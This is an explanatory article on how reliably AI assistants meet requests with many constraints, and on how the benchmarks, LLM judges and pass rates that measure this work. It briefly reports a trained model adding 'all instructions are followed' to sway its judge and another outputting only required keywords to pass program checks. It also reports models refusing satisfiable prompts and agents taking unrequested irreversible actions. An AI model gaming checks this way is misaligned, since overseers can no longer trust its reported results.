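# How reliably AI assistants follow instructions with many constraints, and what this does to users' trust and delegation

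## What it means to follow an instruction with many constraints

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks for it. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People seldom give these products a bare task. A finance manager might write:

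> Summarise this report for the board in at most 300 words, under three headings, without client names, with figures from the third quarter only, in a cautious tone, and save it as a draft without sending it.

The task is to summarise. The rest of the request consists of six constraints, which are conditions that the response or the system's conduct must meet. ("For the board" could count as a seventh, since an intended reader is also a condition, but it is simpler to treat it as part of the task because it is so closely tied to summarising.) The manager wants all six met, and meeting five would be a poor result if the system broke the instruction not to send. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal case, in which users combine several constraints, sometimes adding them as a conversation goes on, and expect the answer to meet every one.

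### The six constraints

| Constraint | What could check it | Where the check gets difficult |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 words | A program that counts words | Do the headings count? |
| Three headings | A program that looks for heading marks | A bold line that works as a heading |
| No client names | A program with a list of clients | "Our largest customer in Leeds" |
| Third-quarter figures only | A reader with the report at hand | A year-to-date total, which includes the third quarter |
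| Cautious tone | A reader | Two careful readers may disagree |
| Saved as a draft, not sent | A program that inspects the mail account | By then the email may have gone |

A verifiable constraint is one that a short program can check, such as a word limit. A semantic constraint, such as a cautious tone, requires judgement. When human readers would be too slow or expensive, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion. Some papers use "hard" and "soft" for much the same division. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) classifies "exactly 100 words" as a hard constraint and an emotional tone as a soft one.

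The line between constraints a program can verify and those it cannot is not always clear. "Without client names" looks verifiable, but a text can identify a client without naming it, and whether that breaks the instruction depends on what the manager was trying to protect. *VerIF* (2025), which describes a training set of 22,000 instructions, counts all format constraints as soft because a short script cannot easily verify some of them, such as a hierarchical structure. By that count, 77.7 per cent of the constraints in the set are soft. The researchers derived the constraints from existing answers, so the figure does not measure what people ask for, but it does suggest that word counts and keywords, which programs check best, are a small part of what a written answer can get right or wrong.

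Semantic constraints also differ in where they can fail. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around business uses, tests mandatory inclusions separately from mandatory exclusions. A model can satisfy an inclusion in one sentence, but it can break an exclusion such as "no client names" with one slip anywhere in a 300-word text. The benchmark also treats format as a separate requirement, because software often reads the output. If the board's document system expects three headings, a fourth can make an accurate summary unusable.

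Constraints also differ in what they govern. Five of the six here govern the text, while the instruction to save a draft governs what the system does. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the constraints on a model that uses tools (functions it can call, such as a search or a mail program) into twelve categories. Only three of these, length, format and content, apply to the final response. The others limit such things as the number of tool calls, the tools and parameters available, or the order of steps, such as requiring authorisation before the model reads certain data. *CCTU* checks all of these with code after every step, so a constraint on action can be as verifiable as a word limit. However, a late check on an action may be useless. The manager cannot recall an email once the board has read it, though she can still cut a 340-word summary to 300 words.

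She arguably did not need to forbid sending. *HINTBench* (2026), which grades records of agents at work, counts it as a violation if an agent moves from looking things up to irreversible operations, or takes actions the user never requested or approved. An agent told only to "save it as a draft" would also fail that standard if it sent the summary. The explicit ban removes any doubt, and people tend to add one after an agent has surprised them.

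### When a wrong result is not a broken constraint

Suppose the summary comes back at 340 words. The model may have broken a constraint it could have met, or it may have been unable to summarise this report properly at any length, because the pages are bad scans or the accounting is too hard for it. A single failed output doesn't show which, so researchers try to establish beforehand whether a model can do the task. Xu and colleagues kept a task in their benchmark only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. That shows the task is possible, but not that the model under test can do it.

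Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested whether adding constraints makes models worse at solving problems. They gave each model problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, and kept the ones it solved. From each correct answer they identified five constraints it already met, such as its length, a keyword or the method it used. They then posed the same problem with those constraints attached, so the first answer would still have been correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 models, solved only 91.4 per cent of its problems the second time, and the weakest solved 64.1 per cent.

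Constraints do not explain all of that loss. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded problems at greater length without adding any conditions, and six models then failed about 5 per cent of the mathematics problems they had previously solved. With constraints, the same models failed about 11 per cent. Roughly half the loss in mathematics therefore needs another explanation, though the losses in programming were often much larger. In these cases the models got the answer itself wrong, so a user who adds conditions risks getting the wrong content as well as the wrong form.

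Misreading the request is a separate problem. "Third quarter" means July to September in a calendar year, but October to December at a company whose financial year starts in April. A model may choose the wrong meaning and then carry out the task flawlessly as it understood it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) attributes the problem to people leaving out what seems obvious to them, and says a request can be ill-posed even when the assistant could carry out any of its readings. OpenAI draws a similar distinction in the taxonomy of errors that accompanies its guidelines for model behaviour. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the term "execution error" applies only when the model understood the task, and a misunderstood goal is classified separately.

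Users often leave out the time period. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. They compared researchers' opening queries with the versions they revised after seeing an answer. The later query added information in 176 pairs, and in 45 per cent of these the opening query had lacked a detail of scope, such as a period, place or population. The queries came from only three junior researchers, so the exact share means little. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from benchmark questions, the agents mostly answered without mentioning the gap. When they did mention it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their answers fitted the original question less well, but the citations supported the claims about as often as before, so checking the citations would not reveal that a summary covered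 the wrong quarter.

Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models whether questions were ambiguous, and most of them recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When the task was to answer the questions, the same models almost always answered without asking for clarification, and even the model that asked most often did so in only about 5 per cent of replies. The study used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, but Wen and colleagues included the newer GPT-5.4 and found much the same tendency not to ask.

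Users sometimes give an instruction before they have decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) distinguishes a speaker who has a settled intention but words it ambiguously from one who has not settled on anything. Its example of the second is a manager who asks a colleague to "look into" an account, rejects the resulting risk analysis, and cannot say what was wanted instead. "Cautious tone" could easily be such a case. The finance manager may find out what she meant only when she reads a draft that is not cautious enough, and greater skill at following instructions would not have got the first draft right.

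In the remaining cases, the system should not do what the request says. If a user asks for third-quarter figures and the report contains none, the system should say so. Zhang and colleagues include about 70 documents, each paired with a question it cannot answer. The model is told to answer only if the evidence is sufficient, and it scores only if it explicitly refuses. They combine these with hard questions that a model should decline if it would get them wrong. GPT-4.1 met requirements about what to include or exclude in 94.5 per cent of cases, but handled only 38.6 per cent of the declining tasks correctly.

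A request can also conflict with an instruction that has more authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, uses a "chain of command" to resolve such conflicts. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions may come from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, or users, and each has a level of authority. If the manager's employer has configured the assistant never to copy board papers into email, the assistant should refuse to save the draft there, even if she clearly asked for it.

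Refusing is right only when no better option is available. *AgentBoundary* (2026) counts it as a fault when an agent stops or refuses even though some next step would have respected the prohibitions and still left a way to finish the task. By this test, an agent that declines to summarise the report because it is full of client names is at fault, since it could have left the names out.

### How language models came to follow instructions

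The idea of following an instruction hardly applied to the language models of 2020. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, continued text, and an instruction was more text to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. This was a reasonable prediction, because a page that opens with one writing prompt may well go on with others.

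Other teams had begun to fine-tune models (train them further) on public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked from the kind of requests that customers were sending. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of good answers for GPT-3 to learn to imitate. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score $r$. The training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned from the demonstrations.

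They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also rated single answers, recording separately whether the model had attempted the right task and whether it had satisfied the instruction's constraints, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less". InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both.

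Ouyang and colleagues report that performance fell when an instruction contained several explicit constraints. Their example, ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, has only about three. The method may have contributed, because a single score rates an answer as a whole. A summary that reads well but exceeds the word limit at 340 words can therefore outscore a clumsy one that meets it at 290.

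### Chat assistants and agents

InstructGPT could only return text, and a chat assistant likewise answers in conversation and leaves the user to act. An agent uses tools to act for the user over several steps. For the manager, it opens the report, reads it, writes the summary and saves it in the mail program. The last of her six constraints has no effect with a chat assistant, because she will do the saving and sending herself, but it may be the one she cares about most with an agent. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, describe how this changes the role of users, who used to evaluate answers and now have to decide what to hand over and when to step in.

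### Trust, reliance and delegation

Those decisions depend partly on trust, which researchers have defined in several ways. The definition that fits best here comes from research on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Trust in this sense is the user's expectation, while reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output or letting it act.

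In the other widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, trust is a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* reconciles the two definitions by placing them in sequence. A person weighs their attitude toward the other party against the perceived risk, and this determines their willingness. The manager might let her agent send the weekly newsletter but not the board summary, because she sees the summary as riskier, even though her opinion of the agent is the same in both cases.

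The distinction between attitude and behaviour matters because the two often differ. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, the manager may be sure that the agent would do a fine job and still write the summary herself, because she knows the report by heart and would need longer to explain what she wants. She may also use a summary she has real doubts about if the board meeting is ten minutes away and she hasn't read the report. Anyone who inferred her trust from a log of her clicks would underestimate it in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

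People can rely on a system too much or too little for what it can do. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglect of automation that would have helped. According to Lee and See, trust that exceeds a system's capabilities can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them can lead to disuse. In their example of misuse, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. It would be misuse if the manager forwarded the summary to the board unread and it contained second-quarter figures, and disuse if she recounted the words by hand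 every week although the agent had never gone over the limit.

These examples suggest that no single level of trust is right for the whole request. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust depends on particular functions of a system and not just on the system as a whole. The manager could sensibly trust her agent on length, check the figures against the report, and judge the tone once she has read the draft.

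Delegation goes further than relying on a system's output, because it gives the system the authority to decide how to carry out a task. Pochampally and colleagues say that an agent's user needs a delegation policy, which specifies what actions the agent may take, under what conditions, and with how much autonomy. The manager's request is a rough, one-sentence version of such a policy. She lets the agent choose the three headings and decide which findings matter. She keeps the decision to send for herself, but this works only if the agent follows the last six words of her request.

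## How compliance is checked and scored

In tests of instruction following, researchers generally send a model a request and check whether its response meets each constraint. The tests differ mainly in whether they do this check with a short program or with an LLM judge that has a list of yes/no questions.

### Checks by program

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of this kind. They defined 25 types of verifiable constraint, such as a word count, a forbidden keyword, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. They made each prompt by adding one to three random constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". They then used a language model to remove combinations that made no sense and reword the rest, and checked the results by hand, which left 541 prompts.

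One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and adds "Use less than 487 words". The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about a dozen words. The program counts the words and records a pass. It would also have passed a response with the wrong name and location, because it checks only the word limit.

Even a check this simple can go wrong. Suppose an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last five words in bold. The underlying text marks bold with asterisks, so a program that searches for the exact phrase won't find it. Zhou and colleagues therefore score every response twice. The strict check uses the response as written. The loose check also tries removing bold and italic marks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line, in every combination. The response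 passes the loose check if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This can be too generous. A 310-word summary with a 15-word last line would pass a 300-word limit, because removing that line leaves 295 words. GPT-4's scores differed little between the two checks. It met every constraint in 76.9 per cent of prompts on the strict check and 79.3 per cent on the loose one.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that some models with only two billion parameters score above 80 per cent on IFEval. They suspected that models had become good at IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than at following constraints in general, because developers often train on constraints from the same list. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new types. To build its 300 prompts, they took requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT, from conversations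 not yet public, and attached one or two constraints to each. Annotators confirmed that the constraints suited the requests. One odd constraint forbids two consecutive words from starting with the same letter, and another requires two statements for every question.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50 per cent on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval and 28.9 per cent on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. That is probably right, but the scores also differ because they deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench. Writing ten palindromes would be harder than adding a postscript even for a model that had never seen either task.

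### Checks by rubric

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 requests into 2,250 yes/no questions so that semantic constraints can be checked as well. For example, eight questions cover a request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. If one review runs to two sentences, the answer to "Is each of the generated hotel reviews just one sentence long?" is no, even if the other nine comply. The first of the eight questions is whether the text includes hotel reviews, so a response gets some credit for attempting the task.

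Breaking a request into separate questions makes human graders more consistent. Qin and colleagues had three experts grade five models' responses to 50 requests, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. They used kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement, to measure how far the experts agreed on which of two models had done better. Kappa was 0.28 for the overall marks and 0.53 for the questions. For the full test, they used GPT-4 as the judge and gave it the questions one at a time.

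*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on harder material. Experts wrote 1,645 prompts and up to 20 criteria for each. Some prompts are single requests with at least six constraints. Others come at the end of a long conversation or depend on a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before the user writes anything). An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks each criterion, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9 per cent. It passed 86.9 per cent of the single requests, but only about 73 per cent of the other two kinds.

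A judge cannot catch a violation that no question covers. Experts wrote the questions for both of these tests. For *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual test, GPT-4o extracted the questions from the instructions, and two annotators checked a tenth of the instructions.

### Two pass rates

Once each constraint has a verdict, researchers can add the verdicts up in two ways. Suppose a test has $N$ requests, request $i$ has $m_i$ constraints, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $j$ of that request and 0 if it does not. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all constraints met:

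$$\text{constraint-level pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

The task-level pass rate is the share of requests for which the response meets every constraint:

$$\text{task-level pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

The product equals 1 only if every verdict in the request is 1, so a single failure makes it 0.

Imagine that the finance manager's agent returns this summary for the board:

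| Constraint | What the agent did | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 words | 288 words | 1 |
| Three headings | Three headings | 1 |
| No client names | None from the client list | 1 |
| Third-quarter figures only | One year-to-date sales total | 0 |
| Cautious tone | Cautious | 1 |
| Saved as a draft, not sent | In the drafts folder | 1 |

The constraint-level pass rate is 5/6, or 83 per cent, and the task-level pass rate is 0. If the test used only programs, it would not check the figures or the tone. Both rates would then be 100 per cent, and the year-to-date total would go to the board unnoticed.

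Over many requests, the constraint-level rate is a poor guide to how many responses are usable. Suppose two agents each handle ten requests with six constraints each, and each agent fails ten constraints in all. Both have a constraint-level rate of 50/60, again 83 per cent. If the first agent's failures are spread one to a response, the manager has no summary she can use as it is. If the second agent's failures fall in two responses, five in each, she has eight good summaries and two that she will reject at a glance. She would surely prefer the second agent, but only the task-level rate shows the difference.

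Published scores use both rates, often under other names. Zhou and colleagues call a constraint an "instruction", so their instruction-level accuracy is the constraint-level rate and their prompt-level accuracy is the task-level rate. On the strict check, GPT-4's constraint-level rate was 83.6 per cent and its task-level rate was 76.9 per cent. The two are close because no prompt was built with more than three constraints. Qin and colleagues report only the constraint-level rate (89.4 per cent for GPT-4 on InFoBench), and He and colleagues report only the task-level rate (77.9 per cent for GPT-5 on *AdvancedIF*), so these scores don't show that the newer model is worse. Some papers combine the two rates. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages the strict and loose versions of both and describes this as the standard protocol. GPT-4's average would be 81.3 per cent, which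 is neither the share of constraints it met nor the share of tasks in which it met every constraint.

Neither rate reflects how much a failure matters. A 301-word summary and a summary that the agent has already emailed to the board each count as one broken constraint and one failed task.

### How good the judges are

Every rubric score depends on the judge. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts on the same 50 requests matched the majority view of their three experts 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for paid crowd workers. The experts' time cost $1,416 and GPT-4 cost $19.40, which explains why most researchers now use a model as the judge.

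Accuracy of 89 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because models meet most constraints. In a newer set of 6,011 responses, people found that 74.6 per cent of the constraints had been met. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore be right about three times in four, without finding any of the failures that checking is meant to catch.

That newer set comes from *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tests the judges themselves. It contains 842 instructions, with about five constraints each, and responses from 16 models. Where no script could check a constraint, two annotators judged it independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers then asked 22 judge models to decide whether a response met each constraint and to rank several responses to the same instruction. The correct ranking put one response above another only if it met every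 constraint the other met and at least one more, so nobody had to decide whether a missed word limit is worse than a wrong tone.

The table gives results for some of the judges. F1 combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score. The researchers computed it separately for constraints met and constraints broken. The ranking column is a Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The people in the first row did not help build the test.

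| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The judges differ little at recognising constraints that a response has met (first column) but enormously at recognising those it has missed (second column). Even the weakest judge scores fairly well on met constraints, largely because they are so common. People are also worse at recognising missed constraints, so part of the difficulty lies in the constraints themselves.

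Judges did better when they went through the constraints one by one than when they compared whole responses, which supports the yes/no method. They did worse when instructions had more constraints. They were also worse at ranking the responses of stronger models, perhaps because those responses were better and differed less. Their judgments were closest to people's on numbers and format, which a program can often check anyway, and furthest from them on style and situation (a role or setting that the response must fit). This casts doubt on some earlier results, such as those of Qin and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4 was the judge and models scored highest on content and style and lowest on numbers and language. Models may be better at tone than at counting, but a judge that overlooks failures of tone would produce the same pattern.

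Judges' errors also affect the two pass rates differently. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3 per cent of the constraints that a response has met, and its errors are independent. A perfect model would then score 97 per cent at the constraint level but, on requests with ten criteria, only $0.97^{10}$, or 74 per cent, at the task level. The system-prompt part of *AdvancedIF* has almost ten criteria per prompt, and o3-mini's verdicts matched those of human experts with an F1 of only 0.723. Some of the failures that He and colleagues report are therefore probably judging errors. Violations that the judge misses raise the score, and nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

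A model can also learn to influence its judge. When He and colleagues trained a model on a judge's verdicts, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. They dealt with this by adding a criterion against self-evaluation. Such remarks don't affect checks done by programs, but a model can pass those checks without doing the task. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model trained on program checks responded to a problem about the price of potted flowers with nothing but the required keywords, repeated in bold.

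### Saturation and the newest models

He et al. already describe IFEval as saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 89.9 per cent on IFEval but only 51.4 per cent on *AdvancedIF*, so a model can score near 90 per cent on IFEval and still fail about half of a harder test.

IFBench has lasted longer. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind it, quotes Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, as saying that most tests in the company's overall index saturate within about six months, but IFBench had not. In May 2026 Grok 4.20 led with 82.9 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 77.1 and GPT-5.5 had 75.9. The live leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts a version of Grok 4.3 first with 83.3 per cent. The leaders are well above the scores of under 50 per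 cent in 2025, but they still have room to improve.

Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored only 54.3 to 58.6 per cent on IFBench, which is surprising because Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the company's overall index. Jackson's explanation is that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following as a by-product. Pyatkin and colleagues also noticed that models differ in whether they put the constraint or the task first when the two conflict. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, one model will repeat "the" to keep the recipe usable, while another will obey the constraint and write an unusable recipe. The second would score higher on IFBench. This difference may explain the Claude scores, and although that is a guess, it is a reason not to conclude from IFBench alone that Claude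 would be worse at the board summary.

Comparable scores for the strongest public models of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, are hard to find. None of them is among the top three on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, so each has either scored no higher than 82.9 per cent or not been tested. Developers now emphasise other results more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, opens with near-perfect scores in mathematics, puzzles and hacking. It is reasonable to expect the newest models to do better than those of May 2026, though the Claude scores show that strength in other areas doesn't guarantee it.

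### What the tests leave out

These scores don't measure how often ordinary requests succeed, and users making such requests would probably see fewer failures than the scores suggest. Researchers choose constraints that are easy to check or that models find hard, while users choose them for other reasons. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived". For *AdvancedIF*, He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had already failed.

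Zhang and colleagues argue that the popular tests focus on word counts, set phrases and tone, which matter for a chat assistant, while companies depend more on exact formats and a fixed order of steps. In their own test, none of the 11 models reached 75 per cent overall, and the rankings changed from one skill to the next. GPT-4.1 came first on output format with 86.9 per cent, but scored only 32.5 per cent when it had to sort a table and return the top rows. A finance manager could therefore learn little from a single overall score about whether a model can do the particular tasks she needs.

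Most program-checked tests are also in English, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) points out. Some checks don't carry over to other languages. A ban on capital letters doesn't apply to Chinese, which has none, and a word count requires deciding what counts as a word.

IFEval and InFoBench use single requests, so they don't test whether a model loses track of a constraint from earlier in a conversation. IFBench has a second version in which the model first answers freely and then rewrites its answer to fit a constraint. *AdvancedIF* has longer conversations, averaging about eight turns in one part and eleven in another, but its criteria apply only to the last response. A model that ignored a word limit in the third turn would therefore not lose points if it corrected the length after the user complained.

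Finally, these four tests grade only text, and nobody acts on that text. Qin and colleagues say they did not assess truthfulness, so a response with invented figures could earn full marks if no question covered the figures. None of the four tests could grade the finance manager's last constraint either. They could check that a response contains the words "saved as a draft", but someone would have to look in the mail account to know whether the agent had sent the message.

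## Why success falls as constraints are added

Suppose a model meets each constraint in a request with probability $p$, and missing one makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. Its chance of meeting all $k$ constraints is then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

By the product rule, an agent that meets each of the board summary's six constraints 90 per cent of the time meets all six in only 53 per cent of summaries.

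| Chance of meeting each constraint | All of 3 | All of 6 | All of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The manager might reasonably call an agent reliable if it meets each constraint 95 per cent of the time, but she would have to correct about one summary in four. To get 99 summaries in 100 right, the agent would need to meet each constraint 99.8 per cent of the time.

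The rule assumes that $p$ stays the same as constraints are added and that failures are independent. In practice, models usually meet each constraint less often when there are more of them, so the rule can be too optimistic. Their failures also tend to occur together in the same responses, so it can be too pessimistic.

### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models 4,527 prompts with between one and twelve constraints each. She drew the constraints from 36 types and used programs to check whether the responses met them. One sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight characters, including "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and without the letter "e", which rules out the words "renewable" and "energy". A program also checked beforehand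 that the constraints in each combination could all be met at once, and rejected about a third of combinations with four constraints and 98 per cent of those with twelve.

With a single constraint, the models succeeded 70.7 per cent of the time. As constraints were added, the constraint-level pass rate fell along a smooth curve:

$$\text{constraint-level pass rate} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

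Each extra constraint reduced the rate of meeting all constraints to 92.2 per cent of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. This rate was about 41 per cent at eight constraints and 29 per cent at twelve. The task-level rate fell much faster, to 5.7 per cent at eight and 1.4 per cent at twelve.

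The next table shows the number of constraints at which each model first met all of them in fewer than half of its responses.

| Falls below half at | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 constraints | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude 4.7 Opus |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Grok 4.1 |
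| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

Twelve of the 15 models' success rates fall below half at three constraints or fewer. Some of these models would probably have done better under other settings. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), which a model that reasons at length before answering can use up. Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. When Vasileva gave DeepSeek V4 Pro more tokens, its threshold rose from three constraints to five. In about half of their failures, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused prompts that were possible to satisfy. The checking programs also rejected some correct answers. In a sample of ordering puzzles marked as failed, about 27 per cent of the answers were correct but in a layout the program couldn't read.

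As constraints were added, the pass rate for constraints on structure, such as an exact number of sentences, fell twice as fast relative to its starting level as the rate for constraints on particular words. Across all prompts, models avoided a forbidden word 89.7 per cent of the time and included required words 80.1 per cent of the time, but they hit an exact word count at most 15 per cent of the time. Vasileva attributes this to the fact that a model can include a required word at any point but has to keep track of a word count until the last sentence. As evidence, she compares the pass rate with a score that gives partial credit. When no word was allowed to appear twice, responses scored 78.6 per cent on partial credit but passed only 28.4 per cent of the time, so the models had evidently understood the constraint. Pass rates tended to fall fastest for the types of constraint with a wide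 gap between the two scores. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, though, because a nearly correct word count earns partial credit and a missing word earns little or none.

For the board summary, this suggests the assistant is more likely to break the length and heading requirements than the ban on client names. But "at most 300 words" is far easier to follow than "exactly 300 words", and client names are harder to avoid than one random word because the report being summarised may mention a client on every page.

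### Are the failures independent?

According to Vasileva, failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying every constraint is approximately the product of the chances of satisfying each one. She tested this on 601 pairs of constraint types by measuring the correlation between failures on the two, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The correlation averaged 0.067, and more than half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The few high correlations were mostly between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic (in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word) had a correlation of 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

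The overall averages don't fit this claim well. At eight constraints, the success rate for individual constraints was 40.7 per cent, which would predict a joint success rate of only 0.08 per cent ($0.407^8$). The observed rate was 5.7 per cent, more than 70 times higher.

One reason is that the average combines models with very different success rates. If one model meets 90 per cent of constraints and another meets 10 per cent, their average is 50 per cent, and $0.5^8$ is 0.4 per cent. But the better model meets all eight constraints 43 per cent of the time and the worse one almost never does, so on average they meet all eight about 22 per cent of the time. In Vasileva's data, GPT-5.5 met 80.2 per cent of constraints at this level and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1 per cent. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three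 quarters of that.

Constraints that differ in difficulty can raise or lower joint success, depending on how they are combined. Joint success rises if the easy constraints fall in the same prompts, because those prompts are easy throughout. It falls well below what the average difficulty suggests if every prompt has one very hard constraint. If constraints are mixed at random, the two effects roughly cancel. Vasileva's mixing was not fully random, because her program removed incompatible combinations (82 per cent of them at eight constraints), which may have left some easy constraints in the same prompts.

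Even a weak correlation matters when eight constraints must all hold. If every pair of constraints had a correlation of 0.067, each model's chance of meeting all eight would rise, and the average across the models would be about 2.7 per cent. (This uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model equally correlated trials.)

| Calculation for eight constraints | Joint success |
|---|---|
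| Average rate of all models, independent failures | 0.08% |
| Each model's own rate, independent failures | 1.5% |
| Each model's own rate, every pair correlated at 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from models that pass or fail a response's constraints together. Vasileva had the models put their final answer between two markers so the checking program could ignore their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers in 47 per cent of its responses and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73 per cent. When the markers were missing, the program checked everything, including the reasoning, and many constraints failed together. Gemini met all the constraints in most of its marked answers, so its overall task-level rate (39.4 per cent) was close to its constraint-level rate (42.1 per cent). DeepSeek's rates were both 22.4 per cent. Vasileva attributes these small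 gaps to the markers rather than to any special skill at combining constraints. At eight constraints, Gemini alone could add up to two points to the average joint success. The mean correlation of 0.067 does not reflect such cases because Vasileva used the median model for each pair of constraints.

Failures also cluster in a model without this problem. GPT-5.5 met 85.8 per cent of constraints when each prompt had six. If its failures were independent, it would have met all six 40 per cent of the time, but it did so at least half the time. Refusals may explain part of this clustering, because a refusal fails nearly every constraint at once and refusals made up 17 per cent of GPT-5.5's failures.

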